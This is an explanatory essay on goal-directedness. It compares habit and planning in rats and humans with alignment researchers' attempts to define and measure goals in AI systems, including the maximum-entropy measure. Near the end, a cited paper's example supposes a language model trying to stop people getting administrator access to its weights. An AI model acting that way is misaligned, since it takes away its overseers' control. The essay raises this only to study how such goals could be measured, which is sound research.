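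On this account, both systems aim at the same rewards, and the brain uses the stored value when it is likely to be more accurate than planning, so a habit is not a failure of reason. The systems can also work together. Programmers often have a program search a few steps ahead and then use stored values for the positions it reaches, instead of searching to the end. Each of its choices is then partly model-based and partly model-free.

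### Storing where an action leads

A system can store something other than values. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a general trade-off in which a system that stores the answers to certain questions can retrieve them with little computation, but can then answer only those questions accurately. A model-free system stores how much reward to expect after an action, whereas the *successor representation* stores which situations to expect and keeps their values separately.

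Formally, M(s, s′) is the number of times the animal can expect to be in situation *s′* after starting from *s*, usually with later visits counting for less. The value of *s* is then

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the current reward in *s′*. In the example, the stored prediction is that a press leads to 0.8 pellets on average. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting the cost gives 7. When the pellet becomes worthless, the same multiplication gives −1, so the system passes the devaluation test without searching through any consequences.

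The successor representation fails when the route changes. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door to a passage with probability 0.8, and the passage always leads to a pellet. After training, the experimenter puts the rat directly into the passage, which now ends in an empty room. A planner has stored the steps separately, so it combines the old step from lever to passage with the new step from passage to empty room and predicts that pressing will yield no pellets. The successor representation updates its prediction for the passage, where the rat has just been. It still predicts 0.8 pellets for the lever, because that entry links the lever directly to the pellet and the rat has not been back to the lever.

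| Value of pressing at the next choice | After training | Pellet becomes worthless | Passage leads to an empty room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Successor representation | 7 | −1 | 7 |
| Model-free (stored value) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The stored predictions also depend on how the rat has been behaving. If the passage forks, with pellets on the left and water on the right, a rat that has always turned left will predict 0.8 pellets and no water. If the rat then becomes so thirsty that water is worth 20, a planner would turn right and value the press at 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15. The successor representation still gives 7, because it has the new value of water but no prediction that pressing leads to any. Researchers call this *policy revaluation*, because the best policy further along the route has changed.

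Russek and colleagues were interested in the successor representation because it might explain why planning and habit seem to rely on similar brain machinery, when the two algorithms would lead us to expect quite different machinery. Lesion studies in rats point to neighbouring parts of the striatum, connected to the rest of the brain in similar ways, and dopamine seems to matter for both. The successor representation can be learned from prediction errors much like those that train stored values. The same kind of circuit could therefore produce either a rigid habit or behaviour that adapts to devaluation, depending on its input.

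Replay is another way to update stored values after a change. While the animal rests, its brain could rehearse the steps from lever to passage to room and update the stored values as if the animal had walked the route. With enough rehearsal, the results approach those of full planning. Such a system would pass either test without planning at the moment of choice.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that can separate planning from the successor representation by changing the rewards in one condition and the routes to them in another. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, one of which ends in a larger reward. They then see the sequences only from the middle pictures onward. In the reward condition, the two final rewards have been swapped. In the transition condition, the final pictures have been swapped, so each middle picture now leads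 to the other's ending. Finally, participants choose between the two opening pictures, which they have not seen since the first phase. In both conditions, the opening picture that used to lead to the smaller reward now leads to the larger one.

A planner passes both the reward and transition conditions, an agent using the successor representation passes only the reward condition, and an agent using stored values passes neither. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted more to changed rewards than to changed transitions. They still adjusted somewhat to changed transitions, so they can't have relied on the successor representation alone. They may have combined it with planning or replay.

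However, a planner could show the same difference if it learned transitions more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. The study also tests policy revaluation, which helps distinguish the two explanations because only rewards change. A planner that learns transitions slowly should have no special trouble with this test, but a learner that uses the successor representation should.

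Passing a devaluation test therefore shows less than Daw and colleagues' pairing suggests. It rules out that the rat is acting on a value stored with the action, but not that it is using a stored prediction of where the action leads. A rat with such a prediction seems to meet Dickinson's definition, because it represents what its action causes and combines this with the outcome's current value. But the prediction may be out of date, and the rat would then keep pressing for a pellet even though it had enough information to work out that the pellet was gone.

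### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields one change of behaviour per subject. Researchers wanted a task that would separate planning from stored values over hundreds of choices, and many adopted the *two-step task*. On each trial, the participant chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to situation *a* on 70 per cent of trials and to situation *b* on the other 30 per cent, and option B does the reverse. In each situation, the participant chooses again and may receive a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so participants have to keep learning.

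The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b*, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a win. A planner raises its estimate of the value of *b* and becomes more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads to *b*.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, studied a simplified version with an 80 per cent chance of the usual transition and no second choice. If every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, the model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.75 after the win in *b* and leaves B at 0.5. The planner raises the value of *b* to 0.75. It then computes the value of A as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55 and the value of B as 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

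Researchers therefore look at how often people repeat their first choice. People who repeat it after any win look model-free. People who repeat it after wins that followed the usual transition, but switch after wins that followed a rare one, look model-based. Akam and colleagues report strong evidence that people who know the structure of the task in advance plan, possibly with some model-free influence.

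Planning brings little or no benefit in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and the best model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, while choosing at random at both steps won half the time. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning does not improve accuracy. Someone who doesn't plan in this task may therefore be able to plan but see no point in it. In the simplified version, one situation gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In that version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

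### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues showed that the simplified version can mislead, although it should make planning easier to detect. Their model-free learner ignored whether a transition was usual or rare, yet the standard analysis made it look like a planner. This happened because of what it had learned before each trial. When the learner strongly favoured one option, it was usually right, and right choices lead more often to a usual transition with a win, or to a rare transition without one. Those results were therefore more common on trials where it already strongly favoured its choice, so it was likely to make the same choice next time. When the analysis allowed for the tendency to repeat right choices, the false sign of planning disappeared.

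A cleverer habit survives that correction. The place where a participant wins is a clue to what to do next, whatever the participant chose before. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learned a fixed response to each of four events:

| What happened on the last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win in *a* | A |
| Win in *b* | B |
| No win in *a* | B |
| No win in *b* | A |

After choosing A, landing in *b* and winning, this agent switches to B, as a planner would, but without considering where B leads. It responds to the last trial as a habitual rat responds to the sight of a lever. Once it has learned the four responses, it doesn't need to learn anything more when the good and bad situations swap. It also won more often than the ordinary model-free learners in the simplified task.

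Because this agent uses only the last trial, researchers can detect it by checking whether earlier trials still influence its choices. That check doesn't detect another agent, which keeps a running estimate of which situation is currently more rewarding. It updates the estimate after each trial by Bayes' rule, allowing for a small chance that the situations have just swapped places. It then follows a fixed rule, usually choosing A if *a* seems better and B if *b* does. Its behaviour looked very similar to a planner's in every standard analysis, and it won about as often. The agent is similar to the tic-tac-toe player with two tables and a switch between them, except that it has to infer which table to use.

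Akam and colleagues could tell this agent from a planner by fitting both models to its choices and seeing which fitted better. But they had simulated 10 sessions of 10,000 trials, whereas a typical human participant completes about 200. Real participants may also use a mixture of strategies that neither model describes exactly.

Akam and colleagues think people are unlikely to have used such habits in most published studies, because the participants knew how the task worked and had too few trials to learn the pattern. They are more suspicious of studies with long training. In one that they cite, people who had practised at length still looked model-based while doing a second demanding task. A second task normally disrupts planning, and an elaborate habit would explain why it no longer did. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, a study of 33 healthy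 adults, found that training did not shift people much towards either kind of control. That result is hard to interpret, because the measured balance would also have stayed the same if people had replaced their planning with an elaborate habit.

One remedy is to change the transitions as well, so that A sometimes becomes the usual way to *b*. A win in *b* then no longer always favours the same next choice, and a habit would need far more complicated categories to track the right one. *Understanding dual process cognition* used such reversals in its experiments and signalled them to participants.

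Ordinary devaluation would also expose the elaborate habits. If the coins that participants win became worthless, the agent with four fixed responses would keep choosing A after a coin in *a*, because it treats the coin as a signal and does not represent its worth. It adapts when the reward moves but not when the reward loses its value. The two-step task tests only the first kind of adaptation, which is one reason to be careful about equating a model-based score with goal-directed action in the psychologists' sense.

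Planning can also look like habit. The title of *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* suggests that a person might plan in whole sequences of actions. Someone who has just won with "A, then left" may decide to repeat that sequence, and will choose A again even if the win followed a rare transition. This person seems to ignore the transition if an experimenter looks only at the first choice.

### Is a goal-directed agent a model-based one?

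Adam Shimi came across the psychological distinction in a standard reinforcement learning textbook, which compares habit to model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour to model-based learning. In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020), he suggested that Shah's idea of a goal-directed agent might be the same distinction. On this reading, the minimax player is model-based, and the table player is model-free if it learned its table from experience. According to the textbook, goal-directed control also lets an animal change its behaviour quickly when its environment changes, much as Shah expected a goal-directed agent to adapt to new circumstances.

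Shimi saw that a typed-in table would not fit the match. He also did not find it natural to call a constantly twitching robot habitual, because habits suit the environment in which the animal acquired them, while the twitching does not suit any environment. He concluded that the two notions seemed linked, but it was unclear whether they were the same or whether the link would help safety research.

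Shah replied that model-based systems are typically goal-directed, since they search for a course of action that earns high reward. But he thought that powerful model-free systems usually are too. His examples were OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and the chess and Go program AlphaZero with its search procedure removed. He wrote that these all "still seem fairly goal-directed". He added that model-based and model-free learning often perform similarly, and that there is a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed cognition.

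Shimi then asked whether a model-based agent that never updated its model would still count as goal-directed. Shah thought it would be less goal-directed, but that an agent might not need a model at all. His example was a program that gets through mazes by following the wall on its right, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. Shimi answered that if the program had learned this rule, it had presumably inferred it from a model of mazes. Shah had in mind a program with the rule written in, which still seemed somewhat goal-directed to him.

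The wall-follower is an awkward case for psychologists' tests. It finds another way to the exit, if there is one, when someone blocks a passage, but it still walks to the exit when someone has made it worthless. The successor representation does the reverse, adjusting to the changed value but not to the changed route. Neither is goal-directed by Balleine and Dezfouli's criterion, which requires an action to respond to both kinds of change. Yet someone watching the wall-follower in one maze after another would find it natural to say that it was trying to get out.

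Shah's game players seem goal-directed for a similar reason. They choose well in a vast number of positions that they have never met before, and nearly everything they do helps them win. But suppose that the rules changed so that the winner lost. Without further training, AlphaZero's network would presumably go on making the moves that used to win, as the table player does. By Shah's own test in tic-tac-toe it would then be no more goal-directed than the table. (This assumes that the network hasn't learned to plan internally, which model-free training does not rule out.)

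So Shah's examples count against Shimi's equation only if we judge a system by how it performs in new positions and not by how it responds to a new goal. Alignment theorists have reason to care about performance in new positions, because the argument about misspecified goals needs a system whose behaviour in new situations serves a fixed end. The system doesn't have to be able to adopt a different end when asked. A powerful player that keeps pursuing its old goal might even be more worrying than one that can switch.

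Shah mentioned that several people disagree with him about the spectrum and believe that intelligence and generalisation require something like search, though he said he did not understand their views very well. Another commenter agreed that every model-based learner is an agent, but not that every agent is a model-based learner. In this commenter's view, whether something is an agent depends on how well it can be described as one, while "model-based" describes how people built it. On that view, looking for a world model in a system can't settle whether it has a goal.

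### Habits without values

The equation of habit with model-free control has its own critics. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, point out that psychologists traditionally understood a habit as a response that a situation triggers directly. A model-free learner does something more elaborate, since it compares the values of the available actions and tends to choose the highest. In their model, a habit grows simply because the animal repeats an action, whether or not any reward follows. If H is the strength of the habit of pressing, each press updates it by

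H(press) ← H(press) + α × [1 − H(press)]

and its strength fades when the animal does something else instead. Neither the pellet nor its value appears in the formula.

Such a habit can't start on its own, because nothing in it favours useful actions over useless ones. Another system has to choose the action often enough for the habit to form. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate how control shifts from one system to the other in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. Action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, their reward rates were swapped. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit continued to favour A until the agent had chosen B consistently for some time. The goal-directed system's influence shrank as the habit grew, then recovered after the swap.

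In the pellet example, this habit and a stored value of 7 both survive devaluation in an extinction test. They differ if pressing continues to produce pellets that now disgust the rat. Each bad pellet lowers the stored value, but each press strengthens the habit, and only the goal-directed system can stop it. They also differ under contingency degradation, because the stored value of doing nothing eventually exceeds that of pressing, while a habit of repetition is unaffected by what doing nothing earns. Miller and colleagues' model therefore reproduces the insensitivity to both devaluation and contingency degradation.

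Evidence from the brain also favours separating habit from model-free learning. Lesion studies cleanly separate habit from goal-directed action, so if habit were model-free learning, we would expect brain activity during model-free and model-based learning to separate just as cleanly. Miller and colleagues note that in most studies the activity overlaps instead, mainly in regions that other experiments have linked to goal-directed behaviour. People and animals also tend to repeat earlier choices regardless of the results, and a system that only repeats past choices would explain this better than one that learns from reward.

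Reward may still play a part in forming habits. In Dickinson's account, each reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, but the animal does not store the reward's value. This is a third possibility, besides habits based on stored values and habits formed by repetition alone. A devaluation test in extinction can't distinguish among the three because they all predict that the rat will keep pressing.

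Miller and colleagues conclude that model-free and model-based learning may both belong to a single goal-directed system that works with values, and that habit lies outside it. But a stored value does not change when the pellet becomes worthless, so an action that depends on it still fails the psychologists' test for goal-directed action. It seems better to class model-free control as neither goal-directed nor habitual. It responds to rewards as the animal experiences them, unlike a habit of pure repetition, but it does not respond to news about an outcome, which a goal-directed action does.

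If Miller and colleagues are right about habits, Shimi's equation groups two different kinds of system as habitual. The table player resembles a habit without values, since its entries would stay the same however many games it lost. A model-free player that was still learning would start to change its moves after the rules were reversed, because losing would alter its stored values.

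## Inferring a goal from what a system does

An observer may be able to infer a system's goal from its behaviour without knowing anything about its mechanism. The commenter had this in mind when telling Shimi that being an agent depends on how well something can be described as one, and several alignment researchers have tried to turn the idea into a definition. Under the simplest definition, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Every system meets this condition, so later definitions restrict which utility functions count or are based on how well those functions predict behaviour.

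### Every behaviour maximises something

The simple definition drew support from *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is making avoidable mistakes. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they like better. If they start with tea, a trader can sell them cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, leaving them with the same drink and three pence less. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences contain no such circles, and meet a few other conditions, chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

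Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* argues that a system can maximise expected utility without pursuing a goal. This rejects the last step of the argument that a very capable AI system would not waste resources, so its preferences would be coherent, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue a goal.

The theorem doesn't limit what counts as an outcome, so an outcome can be a complete history of everything the system observes and does. Shah can therefore use a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the system has followed its policy and 0 to all the others. If the policy picks one definite action in each situation, following it always gives the maximum utility of 1. So a robot that only twitches is maximising utility, as is the person with the three drinks if they value the round of trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments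 imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Simplicity may provide such a connection. A utility function looks more like a goal when it is much simpler than the behaviour it accounts for. The twitching robot's utility function restates its policy in another form, so it is as long as the policy. "Win the game", by contrast, is far shorter than a list of what a good chess player would do in every position.

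Another reply is that coherence arguments describe a pressure rather than a logical implication. Grace (2021) defends a version of this view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, taking goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training could certainly exert such a pressure. If developers reward a system for results, they will tend to remove any preference for going round in circles. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed systems, but it comes from how people train them. The theorem contributes little because, in a world without chance, it requires hardly more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, which the twitching robot has.

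Shah's construction also depends on counting the system's own actions as part of the outcome. Suppose we allow only utility functions that depend on how many pellets a rat eats and that decrease with the effort it spends. A rat that keeps pressing a lever but leaves the pellets in the tray then maximises none of these functions.

Shah himself proposes that a goal should predict what a system does in new circumstances. This excludes the trivial function in another way, because nobody can write that function down without already knowing what the system would do in every situation, so it can't predict anything new. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he doesn't assume that a goal-directed agent has an ordering of preferences.

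### The intentional stance

Dennett had made prediction central long before. He distinguished several strategies for predicting what a system will do. Taking the *physical stance* means working out its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it will do what it is designed to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing how it works. Taking the *intentional stance* means asking what the system ought to want and what it ought to believe given its situation, then expecting it to act rationally on both.

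Anything can be described as having a goal, including a stone that "wants" to reach the ground. But to predict the curved path of a thrown stone this way, one would have to explain why it wants to travel along a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path more simply. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system if doing so is useful for predicting it, even if nothing inside the system resembles a belief.

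The intentional stance is a looser standard than Dickinson's, which requires representations of an action's consequences and their value to cause the action. Heyes and Dickinson argued that psychologists can test for intentionality in animals only under strict laboratory conditions, so an animal that approaches food may not be acting on a belief and a desire. The intentional stance would often still apply to that animal, because assuming it wants the food is a good enough way to predict its approach. The two standards are closer if the predictions must also hold after the food is devalued. Someone who predicts a habitual rat's behaviour from what it wants will wrongly expect it to stop pressing a lever for food that now disgusts it.

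### Agents and devices

Dennett did not say how to measure whether the intentional stance predicts better than its rivals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply a measure by setting two hypotheses against each other. A *device* is a system that an observer describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a system that the observer describes by the function it optimises, leaving the actions to follow from that. Both descriptions can fit the same system, so the question is which one makes its behaviour more probable. If the observer starts out giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

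P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The probability of the behaviour given "agent" is a weighted average over all the goals the observer considers possible, and the probability given "device" is a weighted average over all the rules. A hypothesis that could accommodate almost any behaviour gives each one a low probability, so it gains little support when it fits.

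They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as an agent, it has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, but can make mistakes. If it is described as a device, its next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 contexts. A rule assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are about 10¹⁴ possible rules.

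| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |

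The figures are negative logarithms of the probability of the behaviour under each hypothesis, so a lower figure means a better explanation. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the odds favour an agent by about 940 to 1. The triangle on its way to the blue balloon also counts as an agent despite its detours, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to lead there.

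The last row depends on which agents the observer considers. The figure of 30.3 comes from a hypothesis that lets the agent change its goal on the way. If the agent must keep a single goal, the figure rises to 92.1, and the same movements look like those of a device.

Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer who allows every computable rule and gives shorter ones more weight. The difficulty is that one of those rules is a program containing a goal and a planner, so a device description never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. The observer can penalise rules that take a long time to compute, including devices that plan. But if planning by agents isn't penalised too, everything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends partly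 on how the observer trades off length against computing time.

### Is a habit a device?

One might naturally think so, because "when the lever appears, press" is a rule from an input to an output. The triangle that turned at walls is similar. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains everything it does, and noticing this weakens the temptation, which Orseau and colleagues admit, to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

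A system made up only of fixed responses may still count as an agent. *Agents and Devices* gives the example of the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, which plays Go well even without the program's search. It is entirely reactive, but describing it as a device would mean listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights, while describing it as an agent takes only "it wants to win". By the same reasoning, the tic-tac-toe player with a table could count as an agent in ordinary games, since its 22 entries may well take longer to write down than the aim of not losing. But its responses are still fixed, so it will fail under the reversed rules. An observer who saw those failures would think it less likely that the player was an agent that wanted to win.

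A goal-directed action can also be described as the output of a device. The rule "press if you liked the pellets last time you tasted them" maps a rat's history to its next action, and a rat that followed it would pass a devaluation test. With one lever and one food, this rule is about as short as the goal of getting food the rat likes. With twenty levers and twenty foods, the observer would need a separate rule for each lever, while the goal would stay the same. The agent description is therefore shorter when one goal explains behaviour in many situations.

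As with the thermostat, the observer can say that a rat still in training presses whenever it sees the lever, or that it wants pellets, and neither description is clearly better. So a rat acting from habit in the psychologists' sense isn't automatically a device, though devaluing the pellets can give the observer evidence that the device description predicts better.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

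*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score rather than a choice between two hypotheses. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function than by guessing at random. This requires deriving predictions from the utility function. Assuming perfect optimisation would exclude every agent that makes mistakes, so the paper considers every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve and, for each level, uses the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except the expected utility it achieves. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, so the score is called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

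For a system with policy π and a utility function U, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[ Σₜ ( log π′(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U, *n* is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. E_π means the average over the situations that the system actually meets and the actions it takes there. The logarithms are natural ones. Where there is only one decision, each π′ has the form

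π′(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σₐ′ exp(β × EU(a′, s))

in which EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*. The number β says how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action.

The main example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. Reaching the cheese is worth +1, and missing it is worth −1. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, the most any system can score on one choice between two actions. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. Letting β vary also means the units of utility don't matter. With β fixed at 1, doubling every utility would make a mouse that always goes to the cheese look more goal-directed, even though its behaviour would be the same.

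### Two rats

A simple example shows how this score relates to the psychologists' tests. On each occasion a rat can press a lever or not, and pressing always produces a pellet. Pressing is worth +1 if the rat currently likes the pellets and −1 if illness has turned it against them, and not pressing is worth 0. A flexible rat presses only when it likes the pellets, while a habitual rat always presses.

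In training, both rats like the pellets, so both always press. As β grows, the probability the model assigns to pressing approaches 1, so its logarithm approaches 0. Both rats therefore score 0 − log ½ = log 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose that liked and disliked pellets are equally frequent. The model's probability of pressing is e^β / (1 + e^β) when the rat likes the pellets and 1 / (1 + e^β) when it doesn't. With a large β, the model predicts the flexible rat perfectly, so that rat again scores 0.69. For the habitual rat, a larger β improves the prediction when the rat likes the pellets but worsens it by more when it doesn't, so the best value is β = 0. The habitual rat's average utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, the same as if it tossed a coin. The coin toss is the most random policy with that average, and it predicts the rat's behaviour no better than chance, so the score is 0.

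The habitual rat regains its score if we change the utility function. If pressing is worth +1 whatever the pellets are like, a large β predicts the habitual rat's behaviour perfectly but doesn't predict the flexible rat's at all.

| Occasions when the rat likes the pellets | What is worth +1 | Flexible rat | Habitual rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (training) | Pressing for pellets it likes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
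| Nine in ten | Pressing for pellets it likes | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Half | Pressing for pellets it likes | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half | Pressing the lever | 0 | 0.69 |

Real rats lie somewhere between the two, since most of them press less after devaluation but don't stop. When liked and disliked pellets are equally frequent, a rat's score depends only on the difference between its rates of pressing for each. A rat that presses on 80 per cent of occasions when it likes the pellets and on 40 per cent when it doesn't scores 0.08, as does a rat with rates of 60 and 20 per cent. A devaluation test measures the same difference, so the formal score and the psychologists' test agree closely on this point.

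They differ on whether working against a goal counts as goal-directed. A rat that pressed only for pellets it disliked would also score 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for working against a utility function as for serving it. MacDermott and colleagues note this and say that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

The extinction test causes a more serious disagreement. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function that its actions can't affect. In an extinction test, pressing the lever produces no pellets, so both rats score zero for getting pellets they like, even though the difference in their pressing is what psychologists look for. The formula uses an action's actual consequences, whereas psychologists want to know what consequences the rat expects. The calculation above works only because the lever in it still produces pellets.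 One could apply the formula to an extinction test by computing the utilities as if the lever still produced pellets, but this means assuming what the rat believes.

### Which situations and which goals

The habitual rat's scores range from 0 to 0.69 even though its behaviour stays the same. The range depends partly on the observer's choices about how often the pellets are bad and what counts as valuable.

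MacDermott and colleagues recognise both problems. Their measure describes how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the situations a system encounters, and its score can change when those situations change. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the situations sampled so far. A causal definition of agents builds on the same idea.

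MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to cases where nobody knows the utility function by taking the highest score over a whole class of functions. If the class includes both functions in the table, both rats score 0.69 when liked and disliked pellets are equally frequent. If it includes functions of the system's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, and Shah's problem recurs. They avoid this by allowing only functions of the actions' effects. For the same reason, they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

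Leaving out actions doesn't help with the rats, though. As long as pressing always brings a pellet and nothing else does, the habitual rat scores 0.69 under both "+1 for every pellet, liked or not" and "+1 for every press".

Psychologists have ways to settle both choices. Devaluation creates a situation that would never have arisen in training, and a separate check shows whether the food has lost its value. If the rat refuses the pellets, we can no longer plausibly explain its pressing by saying that it values every pellet. The formula provides neither step, so an experimenter has to know enough about the animal to change one outcome's value and check the result without relying on the action under test.

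MacDermott and colleagues found that an AI policy's goal-directedness score depended heavily on the goal it was measured against. Their policies had to cross a grid from one corner to another without letting the wind blow them over a cliff. Each policy took a best action most of the time and acted at random otherwise. With 10 per cent random actions, a policy scored 2.4 for the task's own reward but 26.1 for the best utility function that their program could find. Both scores fell towards zero as the actions became more random.

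They then enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and scored an optimal policy for each. Measured against the task's own reward, the score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. They attribute the fall to the task becoming easier, because more policies do well on an easier task and doing well is then weaker evidence of purpose. Measured against the best utility function found, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares, even though its designers had rewarded it equally for reaching the others.

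A system can also score as high for pursuing a means as for pursuing the end it serves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action affects a later outcome only through an intermediate one, and the intermediate outcome carries all the relevant information, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the later one. In training, for instance, a rat that presses in order to be full is at least as goal-directed towards pellets as towards being full. Evidence of distant goals should therefore show up early, which helps anyone worried about them. But we can't tell from the score which of the two the rat ultimately wants.

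In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) restrict the goals differently. They ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many *sparse* reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. This excludes the function that rewards a twitching robot at every moment. Their definition is easier to compute, and they tested it in small artificial environments. It still relies on a judgement about what a typical goal looks like, and it might not fit a system whose goal is to keep something constant at every moment.

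### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG shows how well a formal model fits a system but does not reveal an underlying property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments concern odd cases in which no choice affects the utility: a mouse that wants cheese in a grid without any, a stone that can't move, and a mouse that a black hole will swallow whichever way it goes. In the grid, every path is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG gives zero there, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This objection seems weak, since a score of zero for everything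 can mean that the situation provides no evidence. The same reply applies to the stone and the black hole. But the grid without cheese is also an extinction test, and a mouse that searched where the cheese used to be would give some evidence of what it wanted. MEG can't use this evidence unless someone specifies what the mouse believes.

Their argument about how finely goals can be described is stronger. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or to keep the cheese from other mice. Any description of a goal can be made slightly more detailed and still fit the behaviour equally well. They apply the argument to AI safety by comparing the mouse to a language model that might be trying to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights, where the researcher also has to say what would count as trying.

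Experimenters can rule out some of these alternatives. If a rat that has eaten its fill of one food works less for that food but just as hard for another, its goal was not simply to eat. But each experiment rules out only the alternatives it was designed to test. Psychologists face the same problem with a person who is full of popcorn but keeps pressing to earn some for later.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats the rest of the world as if it contained no other agents. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and on what the other expects of it. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions or strategies, so a score may be impossible to compute in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that being unable to measure goal-directedness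 isn't evidence that it is absent.

They think looking inside the system does not settle the matter either, because the same goal can be implemented in many ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, though they admit that their choice of program may be to blame. The experiment is also weak evidence about goals, because a network that sorts points into two groups has no goal in either the psychologists' or the alignment theorists' sense. Other researchers look for goals in a network's activity as it runs, which may be more informative than its raw weights.

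The best support for their position comes from Dennett. If having a goal just means that the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well, then two observers could attribute different goals to the same system, and both could be right for their own purposes. Anyone who adopts Dennett's view and then claims to have measured the system's real goal contradicts part of that view. MacDermott and colleagues nearly concede this when they describe their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. They add that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness, which suggests they still think there is a fact about goal-directedness that the evidence can miss.

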